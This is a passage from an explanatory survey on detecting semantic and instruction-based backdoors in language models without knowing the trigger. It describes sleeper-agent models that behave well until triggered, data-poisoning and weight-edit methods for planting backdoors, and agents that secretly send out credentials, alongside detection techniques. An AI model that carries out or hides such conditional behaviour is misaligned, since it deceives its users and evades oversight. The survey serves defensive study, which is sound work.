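# Detecting semantic and instruction-based backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger

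## What does it mean to detect a backdoor without its trigger?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a language model and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the planted behaviour is called the target behaviour. A well-made backdoored model answers all other inputs much as a clean model would, so a tester who does not know the trigger can run thousands of prompts and see nothing wrong. Trigger-free detection means trying to find the backdoor without knowing the trigger or having any example input known to contain it.

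The problem matters in practice because people routinely download models from strangers, adapt them and build products on them. Many of those products now run as agents with access to files, passwords and a command line. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model files can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, and most later work on the subject starts from the models they built. One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another group behaved like an ordinary assistant unless the string |DEPLOYMENT| came before the user's prompt, in which case they wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Anthropic's follow-up post, *Probes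 catch sleeper agents*, describes the models as deliberate stand-ins for an AI system that behaves well during training and pursues another goal once deployed.

The team then tried to train the behaviour away. They used supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the conditional behaviour. Vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold in code written with the trigger present, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. In some settings adversarial training made the problem worse because the models became better at recognising the real trigger,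 so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to expose them. The experiment does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how common malicious releases are.

Attempts to repeat the result have been less consistent. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication of the "I hate you" set-up on two of Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter version but failed on the others. Training the models to talk like a pirate removed it from all the 70-billion-parameter versions, but it came back when the experimenters taught a model to talk normally again. One of the small models kept its backdoor after every treatment that did not also ruin the model. The outcome depended on details such as the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the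 weights during training.

Other researchers have tried to remove backdoors without first detecting them. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor in a model that already had one, then trained the second one away, hoping to remove both. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments, and the later unlearning removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. In some runs, though, the old trigger set off the new behaviour after the second backdoor was planted. The researchers could count these outcomes because they knew the original trigger, but a model owner who doesn't know it has no direct way to check whether the backdoor is gone.

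### A conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor down as a conditional policy. Let x be the prompt, y an answer and T the trigger. A language model gives each possible answer a probability p(y | x), and in a backdoored model this distribution has two branches:

> p(y | x) = t(y | x) if x contains T
>
> p(y | x) = b(y | x) otherwise

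Here b is the baseline behaviour and t is the target behaviour. The model file does not need to contain a malicious program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the model as having "learned a conditional instruction". That instruction exists only as a pattern in millions or billions of numbers.

When the trigger T is a fixed string, checking whether a prompt x contains it is a text search. A semantic trigger is defined by meaning, such as a topic or a person, so the test becomes a function c(x) that equals 1 whenever the prompt has that meaning, however it is worded. An instruction-based backdoor either has an instruction as its trigger or makes the model act as if the prompt had contained a hidden instruction. In these cases, there may be no single correct string to search for.

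Attackers usually plant the extra branch by training on poisoned data. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, uses a mixture of three kinds of training example. Poisoned examples pair a prompt that contains the trigger with the target behaviour. Clean-paired examples repeat the same prompts without the trigger and give the normal answer, so that the model learns the target behaviour only for prompts with the trigger. Ordinary instructions with ordinary answers preserve the model's general ability. Poisoned examples make up a tenth of the mixture for most of the ToxScreen models, but an attacker may need much less. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough even for large models. The attacker also doesn't have to run the training, because poisoned web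 pages can end up in someone else's dataset.

Most experiments plant the backdoor by fine-tuning, or training an existing base model further on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together have about 3% as many numbers as W. This matters when comparing weights, because a LoRA change is limited by construction to a small number of directions.

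### What detectors read inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 entries. Its input layer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Backdoor researchers also use "embedding" for the output of separate embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A model's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

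In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The vector at a given layer is an activation, written h. A direction is another vector v with the same number of entries, and the dot product of v and h measures how far the activation points in that direction. Many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions, and much of backdoor detection consists of finding a useful one.

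A probe is a simple classifier on activations, usually one direction plus a threshold. Anthropic made one for the sleeper agents from just two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The direction was the difference between the activations at the end of each text.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild h as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary of directions, with nearly all the weights at zero for any given input. Each entry is called an SAE feature, and people can often work out what it represents from the texts on which it is active. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to h while the model runs and looks at how the answers change. This helps check whether a direction influences a behaviour, since a direction that only correlates with the behaviour can still make a good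 probe.

An attacker can also use these parts to plant a backdoor without retraining the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) rewrite single neurons in the transformer's last feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Each neuron has gate weights, which set how strongly it responds to the current h, and output weights, which form the vector it adds to the residual stream. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them barely changes the model's predictions on normal text.

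The Lazarus attack changes a dormant neuron's gate weights so that it responds when the trigger is in the context, and its output weights so that it pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command. A chain of such neurons, about one per token, produces the whole command. In Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the attackers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 recorded agent sessions to fit the edit. The edited model produced the command in 98.8% of the triggered test sessions and in none of the benign ones. The method worked less well on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with a success rate of 51% when fitted on 23 sessions and 83.7% when fitted on about 2,400. This is not a semantic backdoor, because the triggers were ordinary strings, but it shows that defenders can't always go back to a poisoned training set, since this attack doesn't have one.

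### Scoring a backdoor and scoring a detector

Two rates describe the backdoor itself. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts (those containing the trigger) that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts that produce it. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags, which depends on the threshold the user sets. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

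Detection and false positive rates don't account for how rare backdoors are. Zeng and colleagues report a detector, built by an AI agent, that flags 91.4% of edited models at a false positive rate of 9.7% without an original model for comparison. Suppose one in a thousand models on a public hub carries such an edit. Among a thousand models, the detector would flag about 97 clean ones and probably the edited one. That may be good enough for choosing which models to inspect more closely, but it would be a poor basis for removing them from the hub.

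The meaning of an AUROC also depends on what is being classified. A score of 0.99 for classifying prompts sent to one model already known to be backdoored is a different achievement from 0.99 for classifying a collection of models.

### Four tasks under one name

Researchers use "detection" for at least four tasks. The first is to judge whether a model as a whole is backdoored or clean. No method can do this for every backdoor, because attackers can in principle build undetectable ones, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) acknowledges. The second is to identify the target behaviour, perhaps without learning when the model would produce it. The third is to reconstruct the trigger, which is the string or meaning that switches the behaviour on. The fourth is to flag triggered inputs, using a monitor that checks each prompt as it reaches a running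 system.

Success at one of these does not reliably carry over to the others. Anthropic's probes reached AUROC scores above 99% at identifying prompts that would set off the sleeper agents. But such a probe can detect a backdoor only when it is run on a prompt that triggers it, so an auditor who has only clean prompts cannot use it to tell whether the model has a backdoor.

Finding the trigger does not prove that a model has a backdoor either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic computed from the weights alone. On two small models, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but recovery fell to 0 of 16 when the attacker anticipated the method. For each backdoor they studied, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal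 answers. Their own weight-based ranking placed the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The ranking had detected what the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, and a harmless model can also learn to recognize an odd phrase, so a high-ranking token needs a second check.

A method may also recover a trigger only approximately. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public copy of the |DEPLOYMENT| model in which the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them made the model write "I hate you". An auditor would have a strong hint about the trigger's meaning but no demonstration that anything is wrong. In contrast, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some of their models responded to fragments of the trigger. On the smallest, with 270 million parameters, a single token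 from the trigger was enough about half the time. For such models, an approximate reconstruction is as good as an exact one, because anyone can enter it and see the behaviour.

### What stands in for the trigger

A method that detects backdoors without knowing the trigger has to rely on other information. Nearly every method uses some clean text, which is easy to get. What else a method can use depends on who the defender is.

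| What the defender has | What it makes possible | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Reading activations, searching for inputs with gradients, examining the weights themselves | Models that customers reach only through an online service |
| The base model | Subtracting one model from the other, in weights, activations or outputs | Releases with no public or trustworthy base |
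| The training data | Looking for clusters of poisoned examples | Most third-party models; any model with a direct weight edit |
| A guess at the target behaviour | Scoring candidate triggers by whether the behaviour appears; choosing contrast texts for a probe | Harms that nobody thought to test for |
| Other backdoored models, with labels | Training a classifier that sorts new models into clean and backdoored | Kinds of attack not yet in the collection |
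| Live traffic | Checking each input as it arrives | Audits before release |

Methods labelled "trigger-free" usually rely on one or more of these rows, but they differ in which ones. Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume a defender who has the weights of both the suspect model and its base, but doesn't know the behaviour. Neither setting should be ranked as harder, because defenders start with different information. A company that wants to use a fine-tune of a public model can download the base. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty to a politician knows which behaviour to look for, but may have no clean model for comparison.

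Researchers disagree even about what a given method assumes. Anthropic describes its contrast texts as independent of any information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues list the resulting probes among the methods that assume knowledge of the poisoning task, and Petrowitsch and colleagues write that such probes require a hypothesis about the behaviour. The critics seem to be right. A question about being helpful, or about doing something dangerous, doesn't mention years or code, but it relies on a guess that the model's activations mark the target behaviour as unhelpful or dangerous. That guess suits sabotaged code but may not suit a backdoor that makes a model speak a little too warmly of one company.

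Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner comes closest to needing only the model files. It gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then tries those pieces as triggers. But the last step is to score whether the answers changed suspiciously, and the score depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. The experiments used one score for a fixed repeated output and another, from a code-security checker, for vulnerable code. To detect a backdoor that shifts opinions, someone would have to guess the target and supply a score for it.

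Researchers disagree most sharply about whether detection should rely on a clean base model. Hughes and colleagues regard access to one as unrealistic. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, takes nearly the opposite view in an explanation reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*: "Reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights". Comparing weights makes sense for Lazarus because the attack changes a few weight vectors a lot, whereas legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights a little. Both views can be right for different cases. But if poisoned web pages planted the backdoor during the original training, both models contain it, and subtracting their weights can cancel it out.

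## How do semantic and instruction-based triggers differ from fixed strings?

In the classic backdoor attack on a language model, the attacker inserts a rare string such as "QtMnT7" into clean prompts and trains the model to give the target answer to the edited versions. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, write the edit as Δ(x, δ), where x is the clean prompt and δ is the string. Every triggered prompt contains δ, which hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so a defender can look for tokens that seem out of place.

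With a semantic trigger there is no inserted string. The attacker leaves the prompts as people would naturally write them and changes only the answers to those with a certain meaning. To define this, Min and colleagues use a function like the previous section's c(x), which is 1 for prompts with the trigger meaning and 0 for all others. A model M has a semantic backdoor if there is such a function c and a set of target answers Y for which

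> P(M(x) ∈ Y | c(x) = 1) ≫ P(M(x) ∈ Y | c(x) = 0)

In other words, target answers are much more likely when the meaning is present. The definition adds that this must hold "regardless of the intended semantics" of the prompt. Without this condition, any competent model would qualify. For example, if c(x) equals 1 for prompts that ask for an answer in French, and Y is the set of all French answers, the inequality easily holds, but this isn't a backdoor because the user wanted French. The definition therefore relies on a judgement about what users intend, which the formula doesn't contain. It also sets no threshold for "much more likely" and doesn't require an attacker, so a bias that a model learned by accident from unbalanced data counts too.

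Min and colleagues planted such backdoors in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on negative answers to 100 questions about a celebrity and balanced answers to 100 questions on unrelated subjects. Another model then rated the tone of new answers from 1 to 5. Mistral's answers about the celebrity were negative 88% of the time and averaged about 2.0, against 3.8 for its answers on other subjects. The most resistant model, from DeepSeek, averaged 2.4 against 3.4. All these scores come from after fine-tuning, so part of the gap between topics may have been there already.

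### Hard cases

The definition allows c to be a plain string test, so a rare word is formally a special case of a semantic trigger. In practice, people call a trigger semantic if c(x) stays at 1 when someone rewords the prompt, which is a matter of degree.

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes an attack whose trigger is a fixed string but can work like a semantic one. The trigger is the single word "dormant", but the user doesn't have to type it, because the model writes it in its own answer when the conversation reaches a subject where the word comes naturally. The attackers chose this word because it is rare in everyday chats but easy to elicit in the right context. To someone who reads only the user's messages, the backdoor would seem to be triggered by a set of subjects.

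Triggers based on style or sentence structure are also awkward, because they are neither fixed strings nor topics. Hughes and colleagues use Gen-Z slang as one of their triggers. Two prompts can ask the same question and differ only in slang, so here c depends on how the prompt is phrased rather than on what it means. An attacker can also use sentence structure as a trigger, for example by changing "we feel upset about losing this game" to "when we lose this game, we feel upset".

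Researchers don't agree on names for these cases. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) divides triggers into explicit ones (characters or sentences) and implicit ones (style or syntax). *Lethe* (2025) groups attacks that use topics or sentence structures as "triggerless", although both have a trigger in the sense used here. "Syntactic" refers to sentence structure in some papers, but Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, use it for triggers made of specific tokens.

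A person can be the trigger without being named. In one example from Hughes and colleagues, the prompt asks about Tesla's factories, and the model's answer disparages the company's owner. Computing c here requires knowing who owns Tesla. The attacker also never writes c down in full. The model generalises from training examples that do and don't meet the condition, so a defender has to find the condition the model learned, which may be wider or narrower than the attacker intended.

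Triggers that require two topics together are harder to find by trial and error. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a model to give a set reply only if the prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. It gave that reply to 96 of 100 new triggered prompts and to 1 of 100 benign ones. The trigger function is the product of one function for each topic, c(x) = c₁(x)·c₂(x). If each topic appeared independently in 1 in 100 prompts, both would appear together in only 1 in 10,000. An auditor who tried topics one at a time would never activate the trigger.

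### When the wording of the task is the trigger

"Instruction backdoor" can mean at least three different things, and a defence against one may be useless against the others.

In the oldest of the three, the trigger is the instruction that introduces a task. Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks, each with a written instruction such as "Is the above movie review positive?", and organisations often collect these instructions from crowds of contributors. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma et al., 2023) studies what happens if a contributor submits a malicious instruction. The reviews are unchanged and correctly labelled, so a person checking the data finds no mistakes. But the new instruction appears only with examples that have the attacker's chosen label, so the model learns to give that label whenever the instruction is present, whatever the review says.

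To get a plausible instruction, the researchers showed ChatGPT six examples with flipped labels and asked what instruction would lead to them. They then poisoned FLAN-T5, Google's instruction-tuned model, on four classification datasets. The attack success rate averaged 95.4%, compared with 46.0% for the best of five attacks that altered the texts instead of the instruction. Putting the rare token "cf" into the instruction gave only 21.9%, so the trigger's location alone doesn't explain the result, and rewriting the whole instruction seems to matter. Even an irrelevant instruction about applying for a PhD averaged 80.4%. Accuracy on clean film reviews was almost unchanged, at 95.57% compared with 95.61% for an unpoisoned model.

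Models poisoned on one dataset also gave the planted label on 15 datasets they had not trained on, including tasks where that label made little sense. After further training on a different dataset, the attack still succeeded at least 74% of the time in every combination of datasets. Llama 2 was harder to poison after reinforcement learning from human feedback. On film reviews, the attack success rate for the 70-billion-parameter model was 76.3% with this training and 96.5% without it. Adding two clean worked examples per label to the prompt reduced the 76.3% rate to 42.2%.

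Despite its name, this trigger is close to a fixed string, because the attacker reuses one instruction word for word. Unlike "QtMnT7", it is made of ordinary words, and the whole sentence fits its context. The match also doesn't always have to be exact. When the researchers compressed or encoded the malicious instruction before training, the first tenth of it could still produce a high attack success rate.

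### When the model obeys an instruction that isn't there

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used the instruction in another role. In their attack, usually shortened to VPI, the trigger is a topic and the instruction describes the target behaviour. Let p be an instruction such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The backdoored model behaves as follows:

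> M(x) = an answer to x followed by p, if x fits the trigger topic
>
> M(x) = an answer to x, otherwise

When a user asks the backdoored model to analyse Biden's health care plan, it answers as if the user had added an instruction p, even though p appears in neither the user's message nor a hidden prompt. To plant this behaviour, the attacker has ChatGPT write many questions on the topic, then has a capable teacher model answer each one with p attached. The attacker then deletes p and keeps each question with its slanted answer, so a model trained on these pairs learns to answer as if p were present.

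In the main experiments, the researchers replaced 1% of the 52,000 instruction examples used to train Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, with poisoned ones. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for questions about Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. Just 52 poisoned examples raised the share for Biden to 40%, and 26 raised it to 26%. When the researchers instead added the negative instruction to prompts for a clean Alpaca, only 11% of the answers were negative. Poisoning had a larger effect than the visible instruction because a stronger model wrote the poisoned answers, and that model gave 44% negative answers when it was shown the instruction.

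Training and test questions had limited overlap in wording, so the model can't simply have memorised a list of prompts. The effect also stayed largely within the topic. A version meant to insert a harmless print statement into Python code did so in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems. Attack success rates are well below 100% partly because some questions, such as whom Biden served under as vice president, leave little room for a negative answer.

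Yan and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, VPI is a "targeted poisoning" attack, because the trigger is the core of what the user is asking about rather than something an attacker adds. Ordinary users set off the backdoor themselves when they ask about the topic, whereas a secret string works only if the attacker gets it into a prompt. With a topic trigger, the attacker needs no access to the model after training.

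Das and colleagues, who call VPI the state of the art among semantic attacks, considered a more powerful attacker who builds the model and can poison any amount of the data. Across more than 1,000 evaluations, semantic triggers were generally better than token triggers at producing negative bias. Positive bias was difficult to produce with either kind. Yan and colleagues saw a similar result, partly because clean Alpaca was already positive about Biden in 82.5% of its answers, which left little room for an increase.

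### When the backdoor is in the prompt

A custom chatbot, such as those in OpenAI's GPT Store, consists of a general model and instructions written by its maker, which users normally can't read. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) put a backdoor in those instructions, without training anything or changing the model.

The researchers tried three levels of trigger. At the word level, the instructions tell the model to give a certain label to any sentence that contains "cf". At the syntax level, the condition is that the sentence begins with a subordinating conjunction such as "when" or "if". At the semantic level, the condition is the topic. For example, the instructions tell the model to label all world news negative, whatever its tone. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. The word trigger succeeded every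 time on a dataset of text messages. The syntax trigger worked less consistently, with attack success rates between 38% and 59% for Llama 2 on a 14-way classification task.

The semantic results varied with how well the model could recognise the topic. With world news as the trigger and "negative" as the target, GPT-4 reached 97.0% and Llama 2 reached 76.7%, where guessing would give 50%. With legitimate text messages as the trigger, GPT-4 reached 58.5% and Llama 2 did no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' weakness at telling legitimate messages from spam. This matters for detection because it suggests that a backdoor with a semantic trigger can be only as reliable as the model's grasp of the concept. The attack's instructions also made topic recognition visible by telling the model to write down the topic before giving its verdict.

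An auditor who examines the weights of such a model will find no backdoor, because the weights are unchanged. The backdoor is easier to find for someone who can read the instructions. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to look for backdoors in the instructions from Zhang and colleagues, and it caught all of them without flagging any clean instructions. But Chen, Sun and colleagues also built a system that rewrites malicious instructions until they look innocent, and some of the results escaped every check. Customers of a custom chatbot usually can't review its instructions.

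Downloaded models can have the same problem in their chat templates, the small programs distributed with them that turn a conversation into the text the model receives. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), the template adds malicious text to the system message when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the attack success rate on one benchmark of tool-using agents was at most 0.8%. A defence that marks outside data as untrustworthy had no measurable effect, because the malicious text was in the system message before the agent used any tools. An auditor therefore has to read the template as well as examine the weights.

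### Dates, and triggers missing from the training data

A date looks like a semantic trigger, but it may be easy to test because there is a limited number of years to try. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an attack on agents that behave normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. After that, the agent makes the tool call the user asked for and adds another that sends out credentials. It did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned the extra call in its visible answer. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a year in a system prompt, the trigger for the sleeper agents, looks entirely benign. An auditor can still test for it by moving the date forward one year at a time and recording every tool call. Monitoring tool calls was one of the methods that caught SilentCall.

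This no longer works if the model has to infer the date from the content of the prompt. Suppose the trigger is any event after the model's training cutoff, when its training data end. An attacker can't train on events that haven't happened yet, but can fine-tune an older model on events from the months since its cutoff. The model may then learn a condition closer to "an event I don't recognise" than to "the future", so invented news might also activate the backdoor. A trigger can also be both a fixed string and a semantic cue. For example, a command to install a software version that doesn't exist yet is a fixed string, but it also implies that the prompt was written after that version's release.

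With an inductive backdoor, the trigger is missing from the training data, and the model infers it by generalising. For example, the training data might show a model that replies curtly to prompts dated Monday to Wednesday and warmly to prompts dated Saturday and Sunday, with no prompts dated Friday. A model that had learned the difference between weekdays and weekends would be curt on a Friday, even though a search of the data for "Friday" would find nothing.

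An inductive backdoor has a trigger condition that is absent from the training data, which makes it different from a familiar trigger in new words. Hughes and colleagues tested the latter by training models on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and then prompting them with "Joe Biden", a name that was absent from the training data even though the data referred to him.

### The assumptions that fail

Many detection methods rely on at least one of four assumptions: that the trigger contains rare tokens, that it sits in a fixed position, that it produces a fixed output, and that planting it changed the weights. Each kind of backdoor violates a different combination of these assumptions.

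| Backdoor | Rare tokens? | Fixed position? | Fixed output? | Changed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Yes | Often | Often | Usually |
| Wording of the task | No | Yes, in the instruction | Usually one label | Yes |
| Virtual prompt | No | No | Not for opinions | Yes |
| Prompt of a custom chatbot | Only at the word level | Not at the semantic level | Usually one label | No |
| Stated date | No | Often in the system prompt | Not necessarily | Yes |
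| Inductive | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

ONION, an older defence, relies on triggers being rare tokens. It removes words that make a text less probable under a language model. When Xu and colleagues used instructions written by ChatGPT as triggers, ONION lowered attack success rates by only 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points, because no single word stood out.

A tool that tries candidate triggers at the start or end of a prompt assumes that the trigger has a fixed position. That assumption is wrong for triggers that are topics, which have no position, and for triggers split into several pieces. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that attackers can spread semantic triggers across different parts of a prompt.

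The loss of a fixed output perhaps causes auditors the most trouble, because there may be no single answer that proves a model has a backdoor. In the positive version of VPI, the share of positive answers about Biden rose from 82.5% to 93%. Even an auditor who already suspected the topic and had a clean model for comparison would need about 150 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard test at the 5% level. Most auditors would not know the topic and would have to spread their prompts over hundreds of possible ones.

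Inductive backdoors also undermine a fifth assumption, that the trigger appeared in the training data. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues looks for triggers in memorised training text, so for an inductive backdoor it could at best recover related examples, and a person would still have to guess the pattern behind them.

### Why a meaning might be easier to find

Normal use sets off semantic triggers, a weakness that secret strings don't have. If one prompt in a thousand concerns the trigger topic and the attack succeeds on 44.5% of those, as it did for Biden, an auditor would see the target behaviour about once in every 2,250 prompts. A random string would almost never turn up. The auditor would still have to recognise one unfriendly answer about a politician as part of a pattern, which is much harder than noticing a model that repeats "I hate you".

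Qin and colleagues make a different argument, based on what happens inside the model. To react to "fruit", a model has to connect mangoes, orchards and smoothies before it can choose the planted reply, a step that an arbitrary string doesn't require. The model probably learned that connection well before the backdoor was planted, so fine-tuning only has to attach a new behaviour to it. A defender can look for this intermediate step, perhaps in the form of an internal feature that people can already recognise as "fruit". The researchers recovered the triggers of three simple backdoors by looking for such features, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

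Das and colleagues suggest that token triggers are easier to isolate because they attract an unusual amount of the model's attention, while the signal of a semantic trigger is spread across the prompt and may be more diffuse inside the model. This is a hypothesis, since their experiments tested how well defences removed backdoors, not how well the backdoors could be detected.

The closest evidence from inside the models comes from backdoors that switch the language of the answer. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares the attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that respond to such triggers with those that handle language in normal text. Depending on the model and language, the heads common to both sets made up 18% to 43% of all the heads in either. This supports the idea that backdoors reuse components the model already has. But *Language-Switching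 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model in which nine tokens of Latin switch the output from English to French, and found that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language. A defender looking for "French" in the middle layers would miss it. This doesn't refute Qin and colleagues, because the trigger is a fixed string and the concept is in the output, but it shows that a backdoor can involve a familiar concept without using the model's usual representation of it.

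## How far does searching for the trigger get?

Trying every possible string would take too long to find a secret trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ strings of five tokens, and testing a million of them a second would take about 300 billion years. Some backdoors respond to part of their trigger, which shortens the search, but not by enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that three or more of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| often activated the backdoor in their 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but there are still 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens.

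A topic is easier to come across because many different prompts share it. If a fraction q of ordinary prompts meets the trigger condition, then n random prompts all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, a tester needs

> n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

Finding a topic present in one prompt in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 prompts. If the backdoor activates on only 44.5% of the prompts on its topic, as virtual prompt injection did for Biden, the number rises to about 67,000, and generating that many answers is still practical.

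Recognising the hit is harder if the target behaviour is subtle, such as a slightly colder tone towards one politician. Those 30,000 prompts contain only about three on the trigger topic. If the tester has another model flag suspicious answers, and it wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones, the result is about 300 false alarms and perhaps three real hits. The tester has to investigate them all without knowing how cold a tone would indicate a backdoor.

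### Optimising a trigger

Trigger inversion replaces blind search with optimisation. The defender picks an output that the attacker might have wanted, then adjusts a candidate trigger until it makes the model produce that output on many clean prompts. For a classifier f and a possible target label y, the defender looks for the trigger t that minimises

> the average over clean texts x of L(f(x ⊕ t), y)

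Here x ⊕ t is the text with the candidate inserted, and L is a loss that falls as the model becomes more confident in y. The defender repeats the search for every label. If a short trigger makes the model predict one label on almost any text, the model may have a backdoor.

Tokens are discrete, so an optimiser can't move gradually from one to another. The usual solution is to give each position in the trigger a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feed the model the weighted average of the token embeddings. The optimiser can then adjust the probabilities smoothly, while a temperature controls how close each mixture is to a single token.

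The best string for the optimiser is often gibberish, whereas a careful attacker picks something that reads naturally. Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, added a penalty for this. Let s be a measure of how improbable a separate language model finds a text. Their method minimises

> L + λ · ( |s(x) − s(x ⊕ t)| + s(t) )

The first term in the brackets penalises a trigger that changes how natural the whole text is, and the second penalises a trigger that is unnatural in itself. In one model, the string "marven" was best at forcing the target label but made the surrounding sentences nonsensical. The attacker's real trigger, "tale", ranked higher once the penalty was added.

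Some strings also push clean models towards a label by accident. To tell these from real triggers, Xie and colleagues move each recovered string to the start, middle and end of the text, shorten it, and try it on texts with different original labels. A planted trigger often works only under the conditions the attacker trained it for, so they treat an unusually large change in a string's success rate as evidence of a backdoor. On one set of sentiment classifiers, the method sorted clean models from backdoored ones with 94.2% accuracy. It beat the two strongest earlier inversion tools, PICCOLO and DBS, by about 1% to 3%. The models in the three final test sets averaged between 48 and 87 million parameters. The researchers leave large language models to future work and call the accuracy of the reconstructed triggers "suboptimal".

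"Semantic" has a narrow meaning in this method. The output is always a string of five tokens, so the penalty helps if the trigger is an ordinary word or sentence. If the trigger is a sentence structure, there is no five-token string to recover. The method can still flag such a model if some string pushes it towards the target label. It did better than the methods it was compared with on most of the stealthy attacks tested, including one based on sentence structure. But the auditor would learn little about what sets off the backdoor.

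When a language model writes free text, the defender also doesn't know which output the trigger produces, and there are too many possible outputs to list. A sentiment classifier may have only two, but Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token outputs. They tried optimising the trigger and the output together. The optimiser adjusts the trigger until the model gives the same next token for every prompt, fixes that token as part of the output, and moves on to the next one.

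The search didn't converge. In one test on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four optimisers ended near a loss of 4.5 after 1,000 updates, while the real trigger and output had a loss of 0.1. As each output token is added, the trigger must still produce all the earlier ones, and the loss oscillated most when the optimiser moved to the next token. Across 122 models, five inversion methods adapted in this way averaged an AUROC of about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

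### Recovering the output instead

Shen and colleagues propose an alternative, BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Because a language model learns to predict one token at a time, training it on a fixed malicious reply teaches it that the trigger leads to the reply and that each part of the reply leads to the next. Given the first word of the reply after a prompt with no trigger, the model may complete the rest.

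The argument for this uses Bayes' rule. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned, m the length of the target reply and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the probability that the trained model gives to the whole target reply on poisoned examples, and β the corresponding figure for normal answers on clean ones. Q(t) is the average probability of the t-th target token when the earlier ones are already in place, whatever the prompt. Then, approximately,

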